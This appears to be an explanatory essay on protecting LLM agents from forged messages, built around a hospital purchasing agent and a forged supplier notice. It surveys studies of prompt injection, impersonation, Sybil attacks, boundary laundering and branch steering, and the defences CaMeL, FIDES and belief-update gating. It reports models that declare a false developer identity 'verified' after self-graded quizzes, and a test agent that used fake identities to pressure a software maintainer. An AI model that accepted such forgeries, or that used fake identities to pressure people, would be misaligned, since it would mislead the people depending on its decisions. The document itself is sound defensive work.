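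Models showed clearer preferences when they had to choose between two sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting records about fictional people, places and products. Every model favoured a record with a named source over one without, and 11 of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The two studies may differ because Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news sites with one another, one claim at a time, whereas Schuster and colleagues set different kinds of institutions and people side by side. Someone who forges an agency's name could therefore benefit even if the model is poor at judging how reliable that agency is.

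*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues showing that models can adjust their trust in other agents based on past interactions. This helps impostors, because a model that has received accurate notices from the manufacturer is more likely to trust a message forged in the manufacturer's name.

### Why the model may not ask for a check

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) suggests that a system would miss many doubtful claims if it relied on the model to notice them and ask for an identity check, although the study tested evidence quality rather than identity. Pradhan and Goley ran over a million trials on six models from four families. In each trial, the model read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates, and then gave its own. Some versions attached an impossible statistic to one source's claim.

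In one example, an analyst put a company's customer retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. The analyst's margin of error was far too narrow for the sample size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious in its written reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight. It settled on 52% to 55%, which is 82% to 91% of the way from the other sources' figure to the analyst's.

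The same models usually caught this error when they reviewed the claim by itself. In the conversation, their reasoning contained doubts about it in only 12% to 29% of trials, depending on the model, and even then they often endorsed the source. On average, impossible statistics increased influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Instructions to verify every source's statistics didn't solve the problem. A checklist of the exact errors to look for made Claude Opus 4.5 give less weight to impossible statistics, but also to valid ones.

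This is a reason for the hospital to examine each claim separately before the model sees them together. A review of message 417 alone could cover who claims to have sent it and whether anyone has checked. If the model has to consider this while comparing prices and delivery dates, it may overlook the issue, or identify it and order the Q3 anyway.

### When a summary drops the source

A context has limited room, so agents often condense old messages into notes. The first note about message 417 might read "Message in M's name, sender unchecked, claims that M has withdrawn the P7". A later summary might shorten this to "P7 withdrawn, order the Q3". The shorter version still describes the agent's plan fairly, but it no longer mentions a sender for the agent to check.

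As a rough estimate from Jhang's figures, a summary that turned "someone said" into a plain statement would immediately raise the claim's effect on gpt-6.1-sol from 19.9 points to 25.3, or by 27%. Losing the message number probably matters more, because without it no trigger can lead to a check.

Repeated summarizing is likely to drop the warning that a claim's sender is unchecked, even if each summary usually keeps it. Suppose each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the words "sender unchecked". The chance that they survive is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, after ten summaries and about 4% after thirty. A model that works only from the latest summary can't restore the words if an earlier one left them out.

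Jhang cites a similar finding about people. Hovland and Weiss found in 1951 that people at first discount what an untrustworthy source tells them, but discount it less as time passes. A program around the model can prevent this effect in the model by keeping the provenance record where the model can't rewrite it and attaching the message number to every note.

### When an agent repeats a claim under its own name

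Another hospital asks whether it can still buy the P7. The first hospital's agent sends a signed reply saying that M has withdrawn it. The second hospital checks the signature, and the check passes because the first hospital did send the reply, even though the claim in it is forged.

Checking every message on arrival wouldn't help the second hospital, because it has already established that the first hospital, H, made the claim p. Lampson and colleagues write this as *H says p*. But H was repeating a claim from M, so an accurate message would have been the quotation *H | M says p*.

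Language-model agents can easily make this mistake because they restate what they read. A program that forwards a message copies the sender's name with the text, but a model that answers a question writes a new sentence that may not mention the source. If the claim started with an anonymous account, the hospital's name may also make it more persuasive, given the preference for institutions that Schuster and colleagues found.

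*Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who impersonates the coordinator of a group of agents to send false messages or change who does which task. The survey doesn't measure how often this works. If the agents then report their results under their own names, each report will pass an identity check even though it rests on a false instruction. The recipient therefore needs the original instruction and evidence of who sent it, as well as the signature on the report.

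### When one party uses several identities

Agreement is good evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose the hospital gives a 10% chance that M has withdrawn the P7, so the odds are 1 to 9. An honest report of the withdrawal is three times as likely if M has withdrawn it as if M hasn't. One report multiplies the odds by 3, raising the chance to 25%. Five independent reports multiply them by 3<sup>5</sup> = 243, raising it to 96%. If one person wrote all five, they count as at most one report, and the chance should be no higher than 25%.

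A Sybil attack is the use of many false identities. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker creates thousands of agents with forged Agent Cards, registers them with a coordinator and outvotes the genuine agents. An attacker may need far fewer fake agents to influence a language model. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. They used extra training to reduce this effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences.

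Checking identities later catches the attacker only if the attacker is impersonating someone else. The signatures will fail if the five messages carry the names of real distributors, but they will all pass if the attacker has registered five new firms with their own keys, because each message does come from its claimed sender. The hospital also has to check whether the same party controls the five firms. If it can't find out, it should count agreement among unfamiliar senders as a single report.

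In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a test agent had used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code. The maintainer rejected the code.

### When the model declares a sender verified

A language model may also try to check a sender's identity itself. Abbas and Xu (2026) tested this on five models in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*. The tester claimed to be one of the model's developers and asked the model to write ten questions that only a developer could answer. The tester gave detailed technical answers based on public information and general engineering knowledge, without ever supplying a credential, and then asked for a verdict of "Verified", "Not Verified" or "Cannot Verify".

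Llama 3.2 went through a longer version of the conversation. All five models rejected the bare claim, but they responded differently to the request for a test:

| Model | Response to the request for a test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to write one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Tested knowledge, but said this couldn't prove identity | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote and graded a test | Verified |
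| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote and graded a test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote and graded a test | Accepted the tester as its developer |

Three of the five models accepted a false identity. Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model and no rates over repeated trials, so their results show that this can happen but not how often.

The procedure was at fault because the same model chose the questions, decided what a good answer would contain and graded the answers, and it had no independent record to check them against. Harder questions wouldn't fix this, because the tester could get the answers from public documents, a colleague or another model. A proper challenge and response avoids the problem by testing whether the other party holds a secret key. The hospital's agent would make the same mistake if it "verified" the pump notice by asking the sender technical questions about the P7, because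 a rival manufacturer could answer them all.

Abbas and Xu distinguish judging someone's identity in conversation from changing permissions. Qwen greeted the tester as a member of the original team. But when the tester asked whether that judgement gave access to private information, new tools or looser safety rules, Qwen and Mistral answered no. Llama claimed that it could see details of the system it was running on, some of which didn't match the actual computer, but it refused to reveal server names, keys and other secrets. The evidence about Qwen and Mistral is limited because it consists of what the models said about their own permissions, and neither had a tool it could have misused.

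Separate permissions also protect a purchasing agent less than they protect a chat service. The forger who wrote the P7 notice doesn't need any access. If the model marks message 417 as verified, the agent may treat the withdrawal as fact and order from another firm with the permissions it already has.

Abbas and Xu propose that only an external authenticator should be able to change an identity's status. Text from a user or a model must not change it, however convincing. In the hospital's system, the program that checks signatures would write "passed" or "failed" in the provenance record. The language model could read the entry and ask for a check, but it couldn't change the result.

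### When a false entry stays in memory

A mistaken verdict is more dangerous if an agent saves it. Abbas and Xu give the example of a summary that records the user's role as "developer" and the status as "verified". A later conversation could load that entry without the quiz that produced it, and the agent couldn't tell how weak the evidence was. They describe this as a risk but did not observe it. The other experiments described here also measured a claim's effect within a single prompt or conversation, so they don't show how long a false entry would last.

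False entries will probably be hard to remove. By the time message 417 fails its check, the agent may have used it in a purchase plan, a budget and a list of preferred suppliers, and summarised all three in a monthly report. Deleting the message leaves four notes that still assume the withdrawal. If the agent loads any of them, the claim is back in its context, and the next summary may record it again as the agent's own knowledge.

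Warning the model that message 417 was forged may not fully remove the message's influence. In tests by Guo and colleagues, a hint with a warning next to it kept about half of its effect, at least in small models. The hospital would do better to delete the affected notes and have the model rewrite them from the remaining messages.

To find the notes that a forged message may have influenced, the agent's program has to record which messages were in the context when the model wrote each note. It can't tell which messages the model used, so it has to treat all of them as possible support. The longer the context, the more notes the agent will have to rewrite. If 1% of messages turn out to be forged and the model reads 40 at a time, about a third of its notes will have had at least one forgery in the context. If it reads five at a time, the share falls to about 5%.

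## Placing the check before consequential actions

The program around a language model can block an action the model orders, even though it can't determine which messages influenced that action. The model may store, read and plan with unchecked claims. A separate program, the gate, holds back every consequential action until it has authenticated the senders of all the messages the action might depend on. A consequential action is one that is hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to another agent.

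The gate works only if every consequential action has to pass through it, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. At the hospital, the gate would keep the password for the ordering system, and the model could only ask the gate to place an order. If the model could also edit a spreadsheet that the stores program turns into orders overnight, it could buy a pump without passing the gate. The gate should also be ordinary code that reads the provenance record, because a language model may declare a sender verified after only a conversation.

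A forged claim can also do harm by preventing an action. Suppose a message in M's name says that the pump the hospital needs is already on its way. The agent orders nothing, so the gate has nothing to check, and the ward goes without a pump. The hospital can cover this case by requiring the agent to pass the gate before it cancels a purchase request.

### Labels that travel with a claim

The gate can use information-flow control to identify which messages an order might depend on. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI agents. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything made from several pieces carries a combination of their labels. The simplest reliability labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything that draws on untrusted data is untrusted.

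Labels can also control who may read something. If purchasing and finance staff may read a budget, and purchasing staff and M may read a price offer, only purchasing staff may read a note that draws on both.

Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. A lazy agent can adapt these by listing unchecked messages instead. If z draws on x and y, then:

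> label(z) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

An empty label means that z doesn't depend on any unchecked message. If the only labels were "trusted" and "untrusted", the gate could block an order but would have no record of which senders to check.

Suppose again that the notice withdrawing the P7 is a forgery. It would pass through the system like this:

1. On 3 March, message 417 arrives. The program that receives it saves the original and labels it {417}.
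2. On 3 April, a buyer asks for a pump. The model's context contains the buyer's request, which has an empty label, the notice and firm Y's stock message, 544. The context's label is {417, 544}.
3. The model proposes to order a Q3 from Y, and the proposal takes the context's label.
4. The gate requires an empty label for orders, so it blocks this one and authenticates the senders of both messages.
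5. Message 544 passes and 417 fails. The program discards the proposal and starts the model again in a fresh context, without 417 or any note whose label includes it. The model now orders a P7.

If both messages had passed, the program would have removed their numbers from every label and let the order through.

These labels record influences that a proof search can miss. If an unchecked claim led the model to drop a firm from its shortlist, the claim was in the context, so its number is in the label. But the label also includes messages that did not affect the order. If the model reads 40 messages before each of 50 orders a day, and no message appears in two contexts, the gate must check 2,000 messages, or 20% of the day's total instead of 2%. With the hospital's original timings, lazy checking then takes 301 seconds a day instead of 31. Above about 66 messages per order, lazy checking takes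 longer than checking every message on arrival.

Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues for shortening the label, which finds the messages that influenced a model's response and then generates the response again from those alone. If the model proposes the same order after reading only three of the 40 messages, the gate might check only those three. However, the choice of those three depended on the other 37, so a forged message among the 37 could still have influenced that choice.

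### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the data

Two published systems built to stop indirect prompt injection come close to this design. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text carries them out.

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one of them, CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a program to carry out the request. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before each tool call.

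For a pump order, the privileged model might write this program:

```
choice = "P7 from M"
notice = find_messages("P7")
if quarantined_model("Does this withdraw the P7?", notice):
    choice = "Q3 from Y"
place_order(choice)
```

A hidden instruction in the notice to email the hospital's price list to a rival would have no effect, because the program has no step that sends email. But a forged notice with no hidden instruction would still divert the order to Y. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, in which untrusted data affects which of the plan's existing steps run, though it can't add new ones. To stop it, the hospital would need a policy that blocks `place_order` if the choice depends on an unchecked message.

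The interpreter might not enforce that policy reliably. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a finding by Garby and colleagues that it can miss a dependency when the program skips a branch. Suppose M has withdrawn the P7, but a newer, forged message says the pump is back on sale. The quarantined model returns "no", so the program skips the line that changes `choice`. The variable keeps the trusted label it had at the start, although its final value depends on the forgery. A stricter interpreter would add the condition's label to every variable that either branch could change.

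CaMeL stopped attacks much better than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. But *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lightweight defences based on prompts or filters. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that strict defences of this kind can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

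### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group. If one CaMeL agent includes text from a web page in its request to another, the second agent's privileged model treats that text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Similarly, when the hospital repeats M's supposed notice under its own signature, the receiver trusts the notice as if it came from the hospital.

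Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, has one agent send another a message containing only trusted instructions. Anything that came from a tool travels in separate variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The variables keep a record of where their data came from, and the interpreter blocks any attempt to copy them into the message.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacks per model:

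| Share of attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | Each agent protected separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Every attack that got past separately protected agents used boundary laundering. But the test included no security policies, so it measured whether attackers could change the agents' plans, not whether a false claim could lead an agent to take a branch already in its plan.

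On a different benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before receiving any data. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, and the program continued anyway. A hospital agent could make the same mistake if it asked about the P7 and got an answer about the P6.

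### FIDES checks labels before every tool call

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model revise its plan as results come in. If a tool returns data that the context's label doesn't allow, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy and blocks the call if they violate it.

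Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages below are tasks completed when there was no attack, and the attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged:

| | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
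| Banking tasks | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging tasks | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without a policy, FIDES still allowed 21 attacks, so the security came from the check before each tool call, even for an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted data mainly let the agent complete more tasks under that check. Averaged over the four kinds of task, FIDES's lead in task completion over the ordinary agent with a policy was about 8 percentage points. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the lead grew to 16 points.

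A FIDES policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from the isolated model even if the answer comes from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a hidden instruction. With the pump notice, however, a forger could divert the order just by controlling the answer to "Has M withdrawn the P7?" A hospital using FIDES should therefore not extend this exception to claims from unchecked senders.

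### What an identity check would add

CaMeL and FIDES track untrusted data, but someone has to decide what counts as untrusted, and neither system authenticates the author of a message. Costa and colleagues say that a label could be based on an email address authenticated with DMARC, a standard that lets mail servers check the domain a message claims to come from. In their tests, they instead marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it.

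An identity check would give the system a reason to change a label. Kolluri and colleagues let a person change labels in PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES. In one example, an untrusted email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a trusted context. The user can approve each job separately, or approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. Kolluri and colleagues call the second option endorsement. A signature check could similarly clear message 417 for every plan that depends on it, without asking a person.

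Endorsing a text gives it more authority than verifying its sender should. After a person endorses the email, the agent may follow its instructions. If the signature on the pump notice is valid, the agent may accept M's claim that the P7 is off the market, but it shouldn't follow an instruction in the same notice to change M's bank details. The label should record both the verified sender and the subjects the hospital trusts that sender on.

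PRUDENTIA also shows the model which labels and policies apply, so the model can plan around them. Compared with FIDES, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. A purchasing agent with the same information could avoid opening unchecked messages it didn't need, which would shorten the labels on its orders.

### Checking before a claim enters memory

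An agent can also place the check earlier, between reading a claim and saving it as a belief. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose this in three stages:

- *Propose.* A language model extracts the claim and its evidence from a message and suggests a change to the agent's stored beliefs.
- *Verify.* A program checks the sender's identity, signatures, times and other records. It also traces apparently separate sources to their origins, so that five copies of one report count as one piece of evidence.
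- *Commit.* The program accepts the change, reduces it, rejects it or quarantines it. The agent can't act on a quarantined change or pass it on until verification is complete.

A quarantined change resembles a claim stored as a quotation. The method still checks more than a lazy agent would, because it verifies claims that the agent selects for memory but may never use.

The largest change that the program allows to the strength of a belief is:

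> B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, r measures signs of manipulation such as false urgency, and η sets the scale. Suppose a message would raise a belief by 0.6, with η = 1, Q = 0.5, u = 0.4 and r = 0.2. The limit is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the belief rises by only that amount. Three similar messages could still raise it by 0.72 together, so the program also compares the accumulated strength of the belief with all the evidence for it. A message that fails its identity check should not raise the belief at all.

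Li and colleagues tested a prototype with GPT-4o-mini on 240 four-round attacks. On its own, the agent made 74 unsafe changes to its beliefs. Accepting changes only from sources with a verified origin reduced this to 24, and the full method reduced it to 0. The full method also allowed all 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. Without the checks for shared origins and accumulated strength, unsafe changes rose back to 74.

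The 24 remaining cases show that an agent can verify a source's origin and still accept an unsafe change. Some of the attacks came through a trusted source whose statements gradually changed in meaning. In a separate test of 400 attacks on an agent's choice of tools, however, a plain list of trusted tools stopped every attack, as did the full method.

These tests do not establish whether the method can catch a forged pump notice, because Li and colleagues leave forged records of origin and corrupted registries for future work. They also have not yet measured how much time verification adds.

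*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) deals with agents that send bad answers under their own names. A manager gives several agents the same task and uses a rule called SecMAS to pick the answer most similar in meaning to a sufficiently large group of the others. This can help when an attacker has taken over a genuine agent, which would pass an identity check. But SecMAS relies on most of the agents being honest. A forger who can answer under three of five names has the majority, so the manager has to authenticate the agents before it compares their answers.

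### The case for checking on arrival

Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user or program gets access just because it is already inside the network. The US standards agency NIST set out its principles in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). They include granting access for one session at a time, giving each party only the permissions it needs, and requiring authentication and authorisation before allowing access (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025, *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function*).

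Abdelrazek and colleagues at Ericsson apply these principles to agents that share a store of knowledge about a telephone network. Their design assumes that an agent and the store check each other's certificates when they connect. Only an authenticated agent can register and specify which data it needs. The system then creates a profile of the agent's permissions and checks every query or update against it. If authentication fails, the system ends the session and removes any information related to the agent. The paper reports no measurements of the design's speed or security.

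A hospital that followed this approach would keep the forged pump notice out of its agent's memory. Its programmers wouldn't have to predict every way a claim might affect a decision. Hidden instructions would also pose less risk, because only authenticated suppliers could send text to the model. The extra work might be small, since with saved certificates the eager agent in the cost example needed only 3.4 seconds a day more than the lazy one.

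Advocates of eager checking can also argue that its failures are easier to detect. If the program that checks messages on arrival breaks down, unprocessed messages pile up and somebody notices. But if a lazy agent's trigger fails to flag a claim for verification, the order goes through, a working pump arrives from the wrong firm, and the hospital may never learn that it paid too much.

A gate can partly address this objection by treating a missing label as a failed check. An order with no record of its origins then stays blocked, and the failure gets noticed because a buyer will complain. The gate still fails silently if a label exists but is incomplete, as in the skipped branch in CaMeL. The hospital can test for such failures by sending itself forged notices and checking whether the gate blocks the orders that depend on them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.47% get through (the break-even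 rate in the cost example), it would need about 640 test forgeries with no misses. The result would cover only the kinds of forgery that the testers had thought of.

Defenders of lazy checking can also argue that zero trust supports a check at the time of use, because a sender that passed on 3 March may have had its key revoked by 3 April. Even the Ericsson design keeps checking permissions after an agent has registered. A hospital that verifies senders on receipt would therefore still want a check before each order, to look for revocations and confirm that M stands by its notice.

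Lazy checking does not adequately address the risk of letting the model read text from anyone. The hospital can reduce this risk by authenticating the network connection when a message arrives and postponing only the check of who wrote the message.

### A policy in four tiers

The hospital could combine these ideas in a policy that requires more checking as mistakes become harder to undo:

| Use of the claim | What the program checks first | What the agent may do before the sender passes |
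|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | The connection, the arrival time and whether the message is a repeat | Make drafts and forecasts that carry the message's number in their labels |
| Saving to long-term memory | The sender, before the agent saves the claim or anything based on it as fact | Save the claim as a quotation |
| Telling other agents | The sender, and whether the recipient may read the information | Forward the original message, marked as unchecked |
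| Irreversible acts | Every message in the action's label, including recent revocations, the sender's authority and whether the claim is still current | Prepare the action but not carry it out |

Private reasoning about a claim doesn't require verifying its sender, because the program can discard the draft. An isolated model without tools should read the unchecked text, so that hidden instructions can't trigger any actions. The program itself has to label the text as unchecked, since a model may drop the labels when it summarizes.

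An agent needs to verify a claim's sender before adding the claim to long-term memory, because a false entry can spread into many later notes. It can safely save the claim as a quotation without this check, as long as the program keeps the label that marks it as a quotation.

The agent needs a check before it tells other agents about the notice, because the hospital can't correct a mistake in their memories. The policy needs one exception, since the agent may need to ask M whether it sent the notice. The gate can permit a question in a fixed form, sent to an address from the hospital's own records, because an address in the notice might belong to the forger.

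Before an irreversible action, the gate repeats any check whose result may be out of date. Its approval should cover the exact order, including the product, supplier, price and delivery address, so that the model can't change the order afterwards. If the gate can't complete a check in time, the agent can plan again without the unverified message or hand the decision to a buyer.

Suppose the forged notice arrives on 3 March through a distributor's connection, which passes its check. On 10 March, the model uses the notice in a spending forecast, and the program labels the forecast {417}. On 31 March, the model tries to save "P7 withdrawn" to memory, but the server that holds M's certificates is down, so the program saves only a quotation. When another hospital asks about the P7 on 2 April, the agent forwards the original message and says that it hasn't verified the sender. On 3 April, the server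 is working again, and the gate checks the notice before the agent can order a Q3. The signature fails, so the program discards the forecast, the model plans the order again without the notice, and the hospital buys a P7 from M. The hospital then sends the other hospital a signed message saying that the notice failed its check.
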